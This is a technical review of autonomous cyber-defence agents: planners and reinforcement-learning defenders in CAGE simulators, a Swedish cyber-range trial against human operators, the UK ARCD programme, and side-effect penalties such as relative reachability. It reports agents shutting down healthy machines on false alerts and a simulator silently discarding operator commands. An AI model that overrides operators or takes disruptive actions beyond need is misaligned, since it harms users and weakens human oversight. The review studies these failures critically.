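Hammar and colleagues call their method Causal Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning, or C-POMCP. It adds a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities in the network affect which others, and uses it to remove actions that cannot improve the result. In the final turn, for instance, analysing a machine cannot change the total penalty, so the search ignores it. In CAGE-2, C-POMCP also leaves out three kinds of action:

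- starting a decoy that is already running;
- removing an intruder from, or restoring, a machine that is clean according to the belief state;
- analysing, or placing a decoy on, a machine that is compromised according to the belief state.

This makes the search tree 90–95% smaller. It also prevents some needless restores, provided the belief is right. If the belief wrongly shows a machine as clean, the planner will not consider restoring it.

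Hammar and colleagues prove that C-POMCP's choice converges to an optimal action. The proof assumes an unlimited number of sample states, unlimited search time, a finite number of turns, finite sets of states and costs, a suitable value of c, and exact pruning. Exact pruning is at least as hard as solving the original problem, so the software approximates it. In the tests, the software had 1,000 sample states and at most 30 seconds per decision. The theorem doesn't establish how close to optimal its choices are after 30 seconds.

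More important for a live system, Hammar and colleagues also prove that a defender cannot, in general, work out the effects of its actions by observation alone, because two networks can produce identical observations and still respond differently to the same action. The defender needs either a model of the network or controlled experiments on it, and C-POMCP relies on a simulator. The NATO designers faced the same problem when they suggested letting an agent try out actions on a parked vehicle.

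The 2024 tests compared C-POMCP with POMCP, which is the same search without the causal graph, and with CARDIFF-PPO, the best entry on the CAGE-2 leaderboard. CARDIFF-PPO is a fixed policy trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The table gives the average total penalty over 100 turns. The two planners, C-POMCP and POMCP, had 30 seconds to search for each decision.

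| Method | B-line attacker | Meander attacker | B-line, with rearranged user and enterprise zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIFF-PPO | 13.7 | 17.2 | 429 |
| POMCP | 29.5 | 44.3 | 29.5 |
| C-POMCP | 13.3 | 16.1 | 13.3 |

C-POMCP and CARDIFF-PPO score about the same on the original network. Hammar and colleagues ran only three random seeds and say that not all the differences are statistically significant. CARDIFF-PPO had learned the layout of one network, and its penalty rose about thirtyfold when the layout changed (last column). This is a serious weakness because real networks change whenever somebody adds a server. But a planner also needs its simulator updated when the network changes.

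After 2,000 minutes of training, the learned policy decides in about a ten-thousandth of a second. C-POMCP needs no training but takes 5 to 15 seconds per decision to do comparably well. That delay could matter in a live system, since Blue-17's entire encounter in the NATO scenario lasted 28 seconds.

### Faster planners and better prices

*ACDZero* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the delay by moving the search into training. Its planner first learns a model that predicts how the network will respond and what rewards will follow, then uses that model to simulate 16 futures per action. A neural network learns to imitate the choices that the search favours. Once deployed, this neural network can act without searching, which saves time but means that the consequences of an action are not simulated before it is taken.

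ACDZero was tested on CAGE-4, a later challenge in which five defenders protect a larger network whose layout changes in every episode. Its penalties are closer to the harm an outage causes. According to the rules of *CAGE Challenge 4*, the defenders lose points whenever a simulated user cannot work, including while a defender is restoring that user's machine. They lose more points when the user is in a zone critical to a mission in progress.

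ACDZero's average penalty was 150.0, against 193.7 for an earlier learned defender called KEEP. Li and colleagues call this a 29.2% improvement, but the reduction is 22.5% of KEEP's penalty. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) found that two runs of the same policy on the same test networks could differ by up to 14.9 points, which is less than ACDZero's lead. Retraining made a larger difference. When they repaired some faults in KEEP's training code and trained it afresh from three random seeds, the penalties ranged from 190 to 317. Another published defender, H-MARL Expert, had a penalty of 131 in their reproduction, lower than ACDZero's. ACDZero may well be an improvement on KEEP, but one trained agent's score is weak evidence that its method is better.

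In the same audit, KEEP, a leading defender, restored machines 77 times per 500-turn episode. The attacker was present just before the restore finished in only 46% of those cases, so about 42 restores per episode interrupted clean machines. The simulator also deducts one point per restore, which the published reward tables omit, and these deductions made up 41% of KEEP's total penalty.

Hammar and Li (2026), in *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout*, a paper from July 2026, price disruption more directly. They study a service that runs on several copies, or replicas, and keeps working as long as no more than f of them are out of action. Their cost at each step is

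λ × (1 if more than f replicas are faulty or restarting, otherwise 0) + η × (faulty replicas left alone) + (healthy replicas restarted).

In one set of simulations, λ is 20 and η is 0.2. With seven replicas, f is 3. Suppose two replicas have failed and false alerts point to two healthy ones. If the agents restart all four, the service stops, and the penalty is 20 for the disruption plus 2 for the needless restarts. If they restart the two failed replicas and only one healthy one, the service keeps running and the penalty is 1. A fixed penalty like CAGE-2's cannot represent this difference, because the harm from one restart depends on how many other replicas are down.

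Their planner starts from a simple rule: restart a replica when the probability that it is faulty exceeds 90%. At each step, it simulates both restarting and waiting, following the simple rule afterwards in each case. Each replica has its own agent, and the agents choose in turn, taking the earlier agents' choices into account. Hammar and Li prove that the result performs no worse than the simple rule, up to an error term from the approximations. This guarantee is weaker than optimality, but it may be more useful to an operator who already has a tolerable rule.

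The planner was tested on real software in containers, with emulated power cuts, network failures and cyberattacks. With ten replicas, its penalty score was 146, against 209 for the simple rule (lower is better). Faulty replicas recovered in 1.3 steps on average, compared with 15.1 when each replica restarted every 20 steps. A version for larger systems, in which the agents choose simultaneously and predict each other's choices, reduced the penalty by up to 45% compared with scheduled restarts.

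The simultaneous version has no guarantee. In one simulation with 70 replicas, each agent assumed that the others would follow the simple rule, and the total cost was 43% higher than if they had all followed it. Using a neural network to predict the other agents' choices more accurately brought the cost below that of the simple rule. The NATO architecture left this kind of coordination between agents unstudied.

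### Optimal for the model and the penalties

With enough search, C-POMCP is guaranteed to choose actions with the lowest expected total penalty in the simulator. This guarantee does not cover harms that the simulator leaves out. Restoring a real server might delete orders that arrived after the last backup, but CAGE-2 does not simulate orders. The simulator can also include a harm but assign it no penalty. In Hammar and colleagues' model, there is no penalty when an intruder has ordinary access to a machine, although on a real machine that access might be enough to copy customer records. More search does not help in either case, because it only finds better ways to reduce the same total penalty.

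A penalty that is too low also leads to the wrong action. Suppose the correct penalty for restoring the server in the earlier example is 5, because fifty people depend on it. At a 60% probability of attack, restoring at once incurs a penalty of 5, while analysing first incurs an average penalty of 0.6 × (1 + 5), or 3.6, so analysing first is better. A planner that uses CAGE-2's penalty of 1 would still restore at once.

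Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, measured how much the choice of penalties affects learned defenders. In a corrected version of CAGE-2, they trained 25 agents with the standard penalties and 25 with only a reward of 1 for each turn in which no machine was compromised and the attacker was still in the user zone. They then tested each agent in 1,000 episodes against B-line.

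| Average per 100-turn episode | Standard penalties | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Administrator takeovers in the operational zone | 8.12 | 0.33 |
| Administrator takeovers in the enterprise zone | 21.80 | 1.31 |

The agents trained with the standard penalties protected the operational server very well but let the attacker take over the machines around it. The standard penalties cover those breaches too, so the result is probably partly a failure of learning. Training with a detailed list of penalties can produce a policy that scores poorly even under those penalties. The agents trained with the simple reward also restored machines less often, though nothing penalised them for restoring.

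Bates and colleagues recommend simple rewards as safer, but their own CAGE-2 figures support this less clearly. In the worst 5% of cases, agents with the simple reward allowed about nine times as many disruptions of the operational server as agents with the standard penalties, and had an average of 3.1 machines compromised rather than 2.0. A company that cares mostly about that server might reasonably prefer the standard penalties.

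### Simulated machines and simulated actions

A plan that is optimal in a simulator may also depend on the simulator's faults. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that in the original CAGE-2 software, only some types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine. A planner that searched in that software could learn to ignore the other types. Hammar and colleagues call one link between machines in their model unintuitive, but they kept it because it is in the source code.

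CAGE-2 also simplifies attacks by having the attacker and defender move in a fixed order, whereas real attackers do not take turns. Bates and colleagues varied the order of moves in a second simulator, Yawning Titan. Agents trained with detailed penalties had an average of 5.7 machines compromised when the attacker always moved first, and 13.2 when the order was random.

The list of actions can also be criticized, because a security team might not permit some of them and might need others. CAGE-2's defender may restore any machine at any time. A company might allow that for an office computer but require approval to restore its only order server. CAGE-2 also has no action that blocks a connection or isolates a machine. In the earlier online shop example, blocking outgoing connections was the best choice over a wide range of probabilities. A CAGE-2 planner could not have chosen it, even with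 a proof that its plan was optimal, because such a proof covers only the actions on the list.

*Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) found that certain important actions in CAGE-2 had no effect 40–99% of the time, while decoys blocked up to 94% of some exploits. A defender that does well in CAGE-2 may therefore owe much of its score to decoys, an advantage it would lose in a company that does not use them.

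The criticism can be taken too far, because drastic actions are realistic for some machines. Rice and colleagues point out that companies already use automatic playbooks, fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known attack pattern appears, without anyone approving each case. CAGE-4 also fills one of the gaps by letting defenders block traffic between zones.

### The 2023 assessment and what followed

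In 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute in London published a joint assessment of autonomous cyber defence, with a focus on reinforcement learning. It called the existing capabilities "rudimentary and incomplete" compared with what real networks would demand, and expected the full ambition to take years. From interviews with experts, it drew six requirements for an agent in real use:

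- it adapts as threats change;
- it records its decisions and reasons for later review;
- people can redirect or stop it;
- operators can see what is happening and how well it performs;
- it resists theft and tampering;
- it works on networks that differ from the one it trained on.

Researchers have made the clearest progress on the last requirement. C-POMCP coped with rearranged zones, CAGE-4 changes the network in every episode, and Hammar and Li tested their planner on running software. Finding out whether defenders trained in simulation also work on real machines requires separate trials on those machines.

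The ability to redirect an agent has had less attention. Rice and colleagues found that the CAGE-4 simulator discards, without reporting an error, any command that reaches a defender while it is busy with an earlier action. They wrote a scripted supervisor that ordered a restore whenever it saw a compromised machine. Against an aggressive attacker, only 60% of its orders took effect with KEEP and 36% with H-MARL Expert. When the supervisor waited until the defender was idle, 99% took effect. On a live system, an operator whose order was discarded this way would think the server was being cleaned while the intruder was still on it.

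As of November 2026, Rice and colleagues knew of no defender in production that used reinforcement learning to choose its responses. The 2023 forecast has so far been right about that method. The evidence that such a defender could work still comes almost entirely from simulators and small testbeds.

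## Learned defenders tested against human operators in a cyber range

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned defenders with a simple rule, with doing nothing, and with five people. In spring 2026, the Swedish researchers attacked a network of 37 virtual machines for two hours at a time and penalized the defenders for every machine they took out of service. The researchers found no earlier trial on so large a network. The better of the two agents reduced the total penalty for one kind of attack by about a fifth but doubled it for the other.

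### The network, the attacker and the users

A cyber range is a network for exercises and experiments that runs real operating systems and services but has no real customers. The study used Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range, to host a fictional organisation's system for tracking maintenance, buying spare parts and storing salary data. Before each run, Crate restored every machine to the same saved state.

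The attacker was Lore, a program that chooses and carries out hacking techniques by itself. It needs roughly two hours to reach its goals when nobody interferes. In its guided setting, Lore targets only machines on the fastest route to the payroll server. In its exploratory setting, it chooses targets more randomly, has more techniques available, and takes over many more machines.

Some runs also had simulated users, who exchanged emails, opened files and visited internal websites. A simulated administrator occasionally logged in to other machines remotely and ran commands on them, as an intruder would.

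The defenders received alerts from Wazuh, a monitoring program that ran on nearly every machine. They could respond by powering off a machine or by blocking traffic between it and other subnets (separate sections of the network). They had no command to reverse either action, so a mistake in the tenth minute lasted for the remaining 110 minutes.

### The price of an intrusion and of an outage

The organisation that designed the fictional network also rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Nyberg and colleagues turned these ratings into a cost function:

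cost = Σ (confidentiality + integrity) over compromised machines + Σ availability over powered-off machines + ½ Σ availability over blocked machines.

According to the team's public dataset, *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate* (2026), this penalty accrues every minute. A machine counts as compromised once Lore has run a command on it with administrator rights. The researchers determine this from Lore's own log, so a false alert never counts as an attack.

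The payroll server is rated 2 for confidentiality, 5 for integrity and 5 for availability. Its penalty per minute is 7 if Lore controls it, 5 if it is off and 2.5 if it is blocked, which adds up to 840, 600 or 300 over a full run. If we count only this server and assume either command would keep Lore out, powering it off is worthwhile only if the chance that Lore would otherwise take it exceeds 5/7, or 71%. Blocking it is worthwhile above 36%. The file server's penalty is 4 a minute whether it is compromised or off, so powering it off never reduces its penalty. The true thresholds are somewhat lower, because stopping Lore at one machine may also protect the next.

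These penalties are only estimates of disruption. A penalty starts when a defender sends a command, even if the command fails, and it does not depend on whether the simulated users could finish their work.

### Training in simulation, defending on the range

The agents learned in a simulator because training on the range would have taken too long. The simulator represents an attack as a graph of steps, such as guessing a password or exploiting a software fault, in which each completed step makes others possible. A defensive action removes some of the steps. The agents trained by reinforcement learning for two million simulated steps, while the simulator varied the attacker's strategy, its starting point and the layout of the network.

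The two agents differed in the alerts they trained on. The simulator reported every attack step to the clean-trained agent and gave it no false alerts. For the noise-trained agent, each attack step had a 1% chance of a false alert and a 1% chance of going unreported.

Both use a method that Nyberg and Johnson (2025) developed in *Vejde* for problems whose size changes. It stores the computer network as a list of facts, such as which machines exist, how they connect and which alerts concern them. It turns this list into a graph, and a neural network passes information along the links. The neural network treats all machines of the same type alike, so it can handle a new machine without retraining. In tests on eight other kinds of decision problem, the method scored nearly as well on unseen cases as neural networks trained specifically on those cases.

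Before each run on the range, the researchers randomly removed some of three minor machines, which had no significant effect on any defender. This is encouraging because in CAGE-2, rearranging the network made a leading learned policy perform much worse. But the test was mild because the guided attacker did not target any of the three machines.

During a run, software fetched new alerts every 30 seconds, translated them into attack steps and added them to the list of facts. The agent then chose one action, which could be to wait. The rule-based defender received the same list and powered off or blocked any machine with an alert.

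### What the defenders spent and what they saved

The study included 134 attacks, about 30 for each automated defender. The table gives average costs with simulated users present. Nyberg and colleagues report these costs as negative "returns", but the table shows them as positive numbers, so lower is better.

| Attacker | Defender | Attack cost | Defence cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | Do nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
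| Guided | Rule-based | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Guided | Clean-trained agent | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |
| Guided | Noise-trained agent | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| Guided | People (three) | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |
| Exploratory | Do nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Exploratory | Rule-based | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Exploratory | Clean-trained agent | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Exploratory | Noise-trained agent | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
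| Exploratory | People (two) | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

Against the guided attacker, the noise-trained agent reduced the attack cost by 1,228, from 2,883 to 1,655, but caused 4,157 in lost availability, about 3.4 times as much. Doing nothing would have been better by 2,929. Against the exploratory attacker, it reduced the attack cost by 7,843 and caused 5,565 in lost availability, a net gain of 2,278.

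The loss against the guided attacker is more than ten times its standard error, but the gain of 2,278 against the exploratory attacker is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could plausibly explain the gain. There were few runs, and the noise-trained agent's results against the exploratory attacker had a standard deviation of 4,745 because it let Lore in among the office computers in some of them. These standard errors assume that the runs were spread evenly over the four combinations of attacker and users, which would give seven or eight runs for each automated defender's average.

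Only the noise-trained reinforcement learning agent was more efficient overall than the rule-based defender, although the paper's abstract makes this claim about the reinforcement learning agents in general. The clean-trained agent had a higher total cost than the rule-based defender in all four combinations, but it had the lowest attack cost of the automated defenders in each.

Powering off a machine with an availability rating of 5 for two hours adds 600 to the defence cost. Against the guided attacker, the clean-trained agent's defence cost equals that of having about 20 such machines out of service for the entire attack. The noise-trained agent's cost equals that of seven machines, and the human defenders' cost equals that of between one and two.

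### How false alerts became downtime

To measure false alerts, the researchers ran the network with no attacker and no defender and counted every reported attack step as false. At each 30-second check, the average chance of a false alert was 1.7% per attack step without users and 3.3% with them. A two-hour run has 240 checks, which gives roughly four false alerts per attack step without users and eight with them.

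Comparing runs with and without users shows what the extra alerts cost. The attacker in this table is Lore in its guided setting throughout.

| Defender | Defence cost without users | Defence cost with users | Attack cost without users | Attack cost with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 3,790 | 8,046 | 931 | 1,479 |
| Clean-trained agent | 5,491 | 11,770 | 816 | 1,435 |
| Noise-trained agent | 1,541 | 4,157 | 1,673 | 1,655 |

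Ordinary office work more than doubled the defence cost for all three agents. The noise-trained agent's defence cost rose by 2,616 with almost no benefit, since the attack cost barely changed. For the other two, the attack cost rose as well. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that Lore had more time to act while the defender dealt with false alerts. This is plausible because an agent can take only one action per check, so it can't act on both an uncompromised office computer and the payroll server.

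Users made much less difference against the exploratory attacker. In that setting, Lore scans the office computers and tries to connect to them, which produces similar alerts even when it cannot take any of them over. The defender could not stop the scans at their source because they came from a log server it did not control. A real attacker could trigger such alerts on purpose.

The noise-trained agent avoided some of this damage because it waited more often, in 94% of its decisions, against 88% for the rule-based defender and 85% for the clean-trained agent. The difference comes from how reliable alerts were in training. Suppose, with invented figures, that a given attack step is under way in one check out of 200, and that the monitoring catches it 99% of the time. If there are no false alerts, every alert indicates a real attack. If the false-alert rate is 1%, an alert is real only about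 33% of the time. An agent that trains under the second condition does poorly if it acts on every alert, so it learns to wait for stronger evidence.

At the 3.3% rate measured with users present, the same alert would be real only 13% of the time. So even the noise-trained agent had practised on more reliable alerts than it received on the range. In an earlier simulation study, *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, Nyberg and Johnson (2023) trained a separate policy for each error rate and tested it at that rate. The learned policies did better than the simple rules. Matching the training noise to the range in this way is an obvious next experiment.

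The clean-trained agent did worse than the rule-based defender because it can act on a machine in response to alerts on its neighbours, whereas the rule-based defender acts only on machines that an alert directly concerns. This helps the agent get ahead of an intruder when the alerts are true, which explains the low attack cost, but a single false alert can lead it to take down several healthy machines.

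The alert system could also be better. The researchers decided by hand which Wazuh alerts to count as attack steps, after watching a week of attacks and simulated office work. They wanted to catch every attack, so they included most of the alerts they saw, whatever the cause. A stricter selection would have produced fewer false alerts but missed more attacks. The study therefore measured the agents together with one alert system that was prone to false alerts.

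All of these runs contained an attack, but most two-hour periods on a live system do not. Suppose that the noise-trained agent loses 2,616 in each quiet period, the amount that users added to its defence cost, and gains 2,278 in each period with an exploratory attack. It would then be worth using only if more than half of all periods contained such an attack. This estimate is crude, partly because staff on a live system would switch machines back on. But even if the loss in a quiet period were a hundred times smaller, more than one period in 88 would have to contain such an attack, or about one a week.

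### Five people at a dashboard

The five human participants had experience analysing logs. They watched the alerts on Wazuh's dashboard and used a web form to send the same two commands. Every run included simulated users.

| Participant | Attacker | Attack cost | Defence cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Guided | 1,568 | 804 | 2,372 |
| B | Guided | 2,462 | 1,035 | 3,497 |
| C | Guided | 2,393 | 606 | 2,999 |
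| D | Exploratory | 2,058 | 1,075 | 3,133 |
| E | Exploratory | 1,554 | 1,063 | 2,617 |

Against the exploratory attacker, operators D and E each finished with less than a third of the cost of doing nothing, far below the noise-trained agent's average. They had about the same attack cost as the clean-trained agent and less than a tenth of its defence cost. These two results are enough to show that a person can do this task well with only these two commands, so the harshness of the commands does not explain the agents' poor scores.

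Against the guided attacker, the three participants lost an average of 2,956 points, compared with 2,883 for doing nothing. Only participant A did better than doing nothing. The participants' scores varied by more than 1,000 points, so the 73-point difference could easily be chance. Overall, they did about as well as doing nothing.

Five sessions cannot show how a typical security team would perform, or whether people would do as well on a larger network or at the end of a night shift. The participants were also in an exercise and had every reason to expect an attack, unlike an analyst on an ordinary day. The comparison may also be a weaker test of judgement than it seems, because people could look at the alerts themselves, while the agents saw only a translation into attack steps that discards much of the detail. An agent with access to the original alerts might have recognised more of the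 harmless ones. The NATO designers' doubts about human supervision concerned attacks that unfold in seconds, but this one took two hours, which left people time to think.

### What if downtime cost less?

A company that cares more about secrecy than about downtime would weigh the two costs differently. Nyberg and colleagues recalculated the results for a range of weights, but their formula and their explanation of it disagree. The printed formula is

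total = (1 − α) × attack cost + α × defence cost,

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0, the defence cost disappears and only the attack matters. The text says the opposite: that at α = 0 only availability matters, so doing nothing is always best, and that at α = 1 availability does not matter, so the clean-trained agent is best in most cases. The description would be correct if the two weights in the formula changed places. A reader who applied the formula as printed would recommend the most aggressive agent to exactly the organisations that can least afford downtime.

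The average costs can be used to check the conclusions without α. Against the exploratory attacker, according to the paper, attack costs could be 30% lower and a learned agent would still be better than doing nothing. This fits the noise-trained agent's results with users, since 5,565 divided by 7,843 is 0.71. Against the guided attacker, the paper says attack costs would have to be roughly 30% higher for any of the agents to be worth using. That is about right for the noise-trained agent without users, which spent 1,541 to save 1,231. With users present, attack costs would have to be 3.4 times as high, and this larger figure is the relevant one for an operator with real staff on the network. The three people would have broken even with attack costs 10% higher.

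### Where the simulator and the range differed

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. One is how faithfully the environment reproduces a network, including its users and attackers. The other is how well the agent's task, including its costs, matches the real one. The paper also warns that agents trained without simulated users may learn defences that work but badly disrupt normal traffic.

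Several of the mishaps that Nyberg and colleagues list show the first part of the gap. They originally let defenders delete user accounts, but removed the action because Lore mostly takes over the main administrator account, and deleting that account breaks the machine. An early version of the blocking command also cut the machine off from the monitoring system, so the defender could no longer see what happened there. Simulated users could originally switch machines back on, and they promptly undid the defender's work. The researchers disabled this, although real staff would probably switch machines back on too.

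The range differed from the simulator in other ways throughout the study. Commands sometimes failed, for example because a queue was full. The software could not easily check whether a command had worked, since a machine that has been powered off cannot confirm it. By mistake, the log server where Lore started had no monitoring program, so the defenders could neither see Lore there nor remove it, whereas a defender in the simulator can shut the attacker out completely. A second mistake hid every alert of the type that indicated connections to other subnets.

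For several rounds the attacker, Lore, was malfunctioning, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it. They discovered the fault only when they added the do-nothing defender and it scored as well as the others. After that, they started each day with an undefended run to check that Lore could still succeed.

### Obstacles to real use

Nyberg and colleagues judge their approach "still far from being practical to a real organization", mainly because it is sensitive to false alerts. They also doubt that a single number can express what users and operators need. Like CAGE-2's flat penalty for a restore, their own ratings treat very different outages as equal. Powering off one of the 16 office computers carries a penalty of 5 a minute, the same as powering off the server that handles logins for the Windows machines.

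The researchers also cannot determine what rule an agent follows, though they can count how often it waits. They tried to train a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions, to imitate one of the agents, but the tree referred to particular machines, so it could not represent a policy meant to work on any network. Without knowing the rule, an operator cannot easily predict which harmless events will trigger a response from the agent.

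An automated defender gives attackers something new to exploit. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) reports that engineers at BAE Systems tested this on CAGE-2 for a British research programme. They trained new attackers specifically against the agent that had won the challenge and found that agent highly exploitable. Defenders trained against a wider set of attackers were harder to exploit. The Swedish agents faced only two settings of one attack tool, and the choice of setting affected their scores more than anything else the researchers varied.

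### Trials on other networks

Nyberg and colleagues found a handful of earlier trials on running software, all smaller, with fewer than ten machines and a fixed layout. In one, Iturbe and colleagues trained agents directly on a network of four computers and a measurement system. The network had no users apart from the attacker, and they do not mention false alerts. Simulated users changed the Swedish results so much that success on a network without users is weak evidence that agents would succeed on a live one.

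Training on running software avoids the simulator's errors, but each practice action takes real time. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) reduces the practice needed on the running network by having the agent learn a model of the network during training and rehearse most of its decisions in that model. The network has eight machines and simulated users whose work can look like an attack. For example, an administrator's routine health check produces the same port scan as an intruder looking for a way in. The learned model therefore separates changes caused by the defender from those caused by users, and another component estimates the type of attacker.

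After three days of training, the agent's losses were about half those of two standard learning methods. This is a promising answer to the false-alert problem, though the clean-trained agent's scores suggest that outperforming other learners is easier than outperforming inaction. Du and Kiekintveld also cite an early test of CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE challenges, in which policies trained in simulation succeeded only 66% of the time on the matching emulated network.

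A defender that works on one network may fail on another. *ARENA* (2026) proposes to measure this directly by keeping the attacker the same and changing the environment. The Swedish study used one network with up to three machines missing, so it covers only a small part of that variation.

### The British programme

The largest set of trials comes from Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), which the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded from March 2022 to March 2025. The engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash led the development of the agents, placing over 100 contracts and funding more than £20 million of research. The stated aim was "Full Auto" cyber defence for military vehicles, ships and aircraft.

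Some of the agents were tested on physical equipment. One group of cooperating agents ran on a Dstl replica of the system that controls a Royal Navy ship's machinery. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) calls this a world first for a representative military control system. A "cyber first aid" agent, meant to contain an attack until experts can take over, was installed on an experimental drone, and the first field trials showed that it could carry out its responses. Its developers also planned to limit its choice of actions with rules of engagement, much as the NATO architecture does. Frazer-Nash's accounts of these two trials show that the agents can operate real equipment, but they don't report how often the agents took mistaken actions or how much service was lost.

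For another ARCD project, described in *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, Cheah, Stone and colleagues trained agents in simulation to protect a convoy of military trucks from false GPS messages that divert it. The agents have to block the false messages before resetting the navigation unit. The researchers point out that an emergency-brake signal is always unusual but seldom malicious, and that a defence that filters out engine-control messages could itself endanger the vehicle. They therefore judge decisions by their effect on the convoy's mission, which is closer to what people care about than the number of compromised components.

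The defence company QinetiQ independently evaluated some of the programme's agents. Its *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes how evaluators measured how well users of a military communications network could meet their objectives with neither attack nor defence, under attack, and after the agent attempted recovery. They also checked whether the agent harmed the mission when there was no attack. The Swedish study lacks this last test, which may be the most important one for a live system, since an agent will spend most of its time running when there is no attack. QinetiQ's summary gives no scores, but it reports that moving the best agent from the simulator to a more realistic network revealed differences in how the two were set up, and that more varied training could make agents more robust.

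Bates and colleagues, whose study of reward design the programme supported, argue that the responsibility to measure an agent's risks before deployment grows as test environments become more realistic. Dstl's next contract puts less emphasis on autonomous action. Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025) announced a two-year project on situational awareness, which means working out what is happening on a network and presenting it to human users, or later to teams of people and AI. This is a sensible priority if the Swedish results are typical, because the agents there lost most of their points by acting on meaningless alerts.

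## Penalising side effects that nobody listed

The defenders in the previous two sections all worked from penalties that somebody listed in advance. CAGE-2, for instance, penalises restoring a machine but not losing the orders that a restore might erase. No designer can list every such harm, so some researchers penalise the agent for any change it makes beyond what its task needs. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to remove a computer virus. The agent should avoid deleting files unnecessarily, even if its reward function doesn't cover files.

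At every step, such an agent receives

task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state).

The baseline is the state that the agent's actual state is compared with, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets how much that difference counts against the task reward. With a suitable β, the penalty is large enough to deter an agent from breaking a vase to save a few steps across a room, but small enough that it will still break the eggs it needs for an omelette, because the omelette earns a much larger reward.

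### Keeping a way back

The simplest version keeps the agent able to return to where it started. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies together, one to perform the task and one to reset the environment for another attempt. The reset policy learns a value function, which estimates the prospects of a reset from any given state. If the next action would lead to a state where those prospects are poor, the agent aborts the attempt. In their experiments, this reduced both manual resets and actions that led to irreversible states. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, cite this work as a precedent for labelling tool calls by whether an agent can reverse them.

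A reset policy learns from practice, and a failed practice run on a live database could lose real data. Returning to the starting state may also be a bad idea, for example if an intruder was already on the server.

A penalty for being unable to return to the starting state also fails to limit further damage if the task requires an irreversible step. If the agent has to break one vase, it can no longer return to that state and incurs the maximum penalty, so breaking another ninety-nine vases doesn't increase the penalty.

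### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' answer is to count how many states the agent can no longer reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest achievable average of γᴺ,

where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is at most 1. With γ = 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, a state two steps away has 0.81, and an unreachable state has 0. The relative reachability penalty is the average loss over all states s:

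d = average of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

Suppose an agent has to stop a suspicious program on a server. It can quarantine the program, which it can undo in one step, or delete it without keeping a copy. It can also delete the program after quarantining it. In the baseline, the program keeps running.

| State to reach | From "running" (baseline) | From "quarantined" | From "deleted" |
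|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Quarantined | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Deleted | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

Quarantining lowers only the first entry, by 0.1, so the penalty is 0.1/3, or 0.03. Deleting lowers the first two by 1 and 0.9, so the penalty is 1.9/3, or 0.63. Suppose the task reward is 1 for deleting and 0.9 for quarantining, which is slower. Without being told that the file might be valuable, the agent then prefers quarantine to deletion if β is above 0.17, and prefers quarantine to doing nothing if β is below 27.

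The penalty can level off as damage grows. If a server has many files, each either present or permanently deleted, and γ is 1, every deletion halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so deleting k files gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The first deletion adds 0.5 to the penalty, but the eleventh adds only about 0.0005. The penalty therefore gives an agent that has already deleted ten files almost no reason to spare the next thousand. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could help, but somebody would then have to supply or teach the weights.

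The calculation also grows quickly with the number of states, because it includes the reachability between every pair. Le and Stadler's model of two water tanks has 7,500 states and therefore about 56 million pairs.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. The agent never pursues these goals. It only checks how much each action would change its ability to pursue them. For auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest discounted total reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. The method, called attainable utility preservation, uses

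penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

and gives the agent

task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing),

where λ plays the role of β.

In the example of the suspicious program, suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and each gives a reward of 1 for every step on which it holds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted reward from any one goal is at most 10.

| Auxiliary goal | Q if the agent does nothing | Q if it quarantines | Q if it deletes |
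|---|---|---|---|
| The program is running | 10 | 9.1 | 1 |
| The file is available for analysis | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| The file's disk space is free | 8.1 | 8.1 | 9 |

Quarantining changes the total by 0.9, and deleting changes it by 9 + 9 + 0.9, or 18.9. Dividing these changes by the do-nothing total of 28.1 gives penalties of 0.03 and 0.67. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, quarantining scores 0.88 and deleting scores 0.55.

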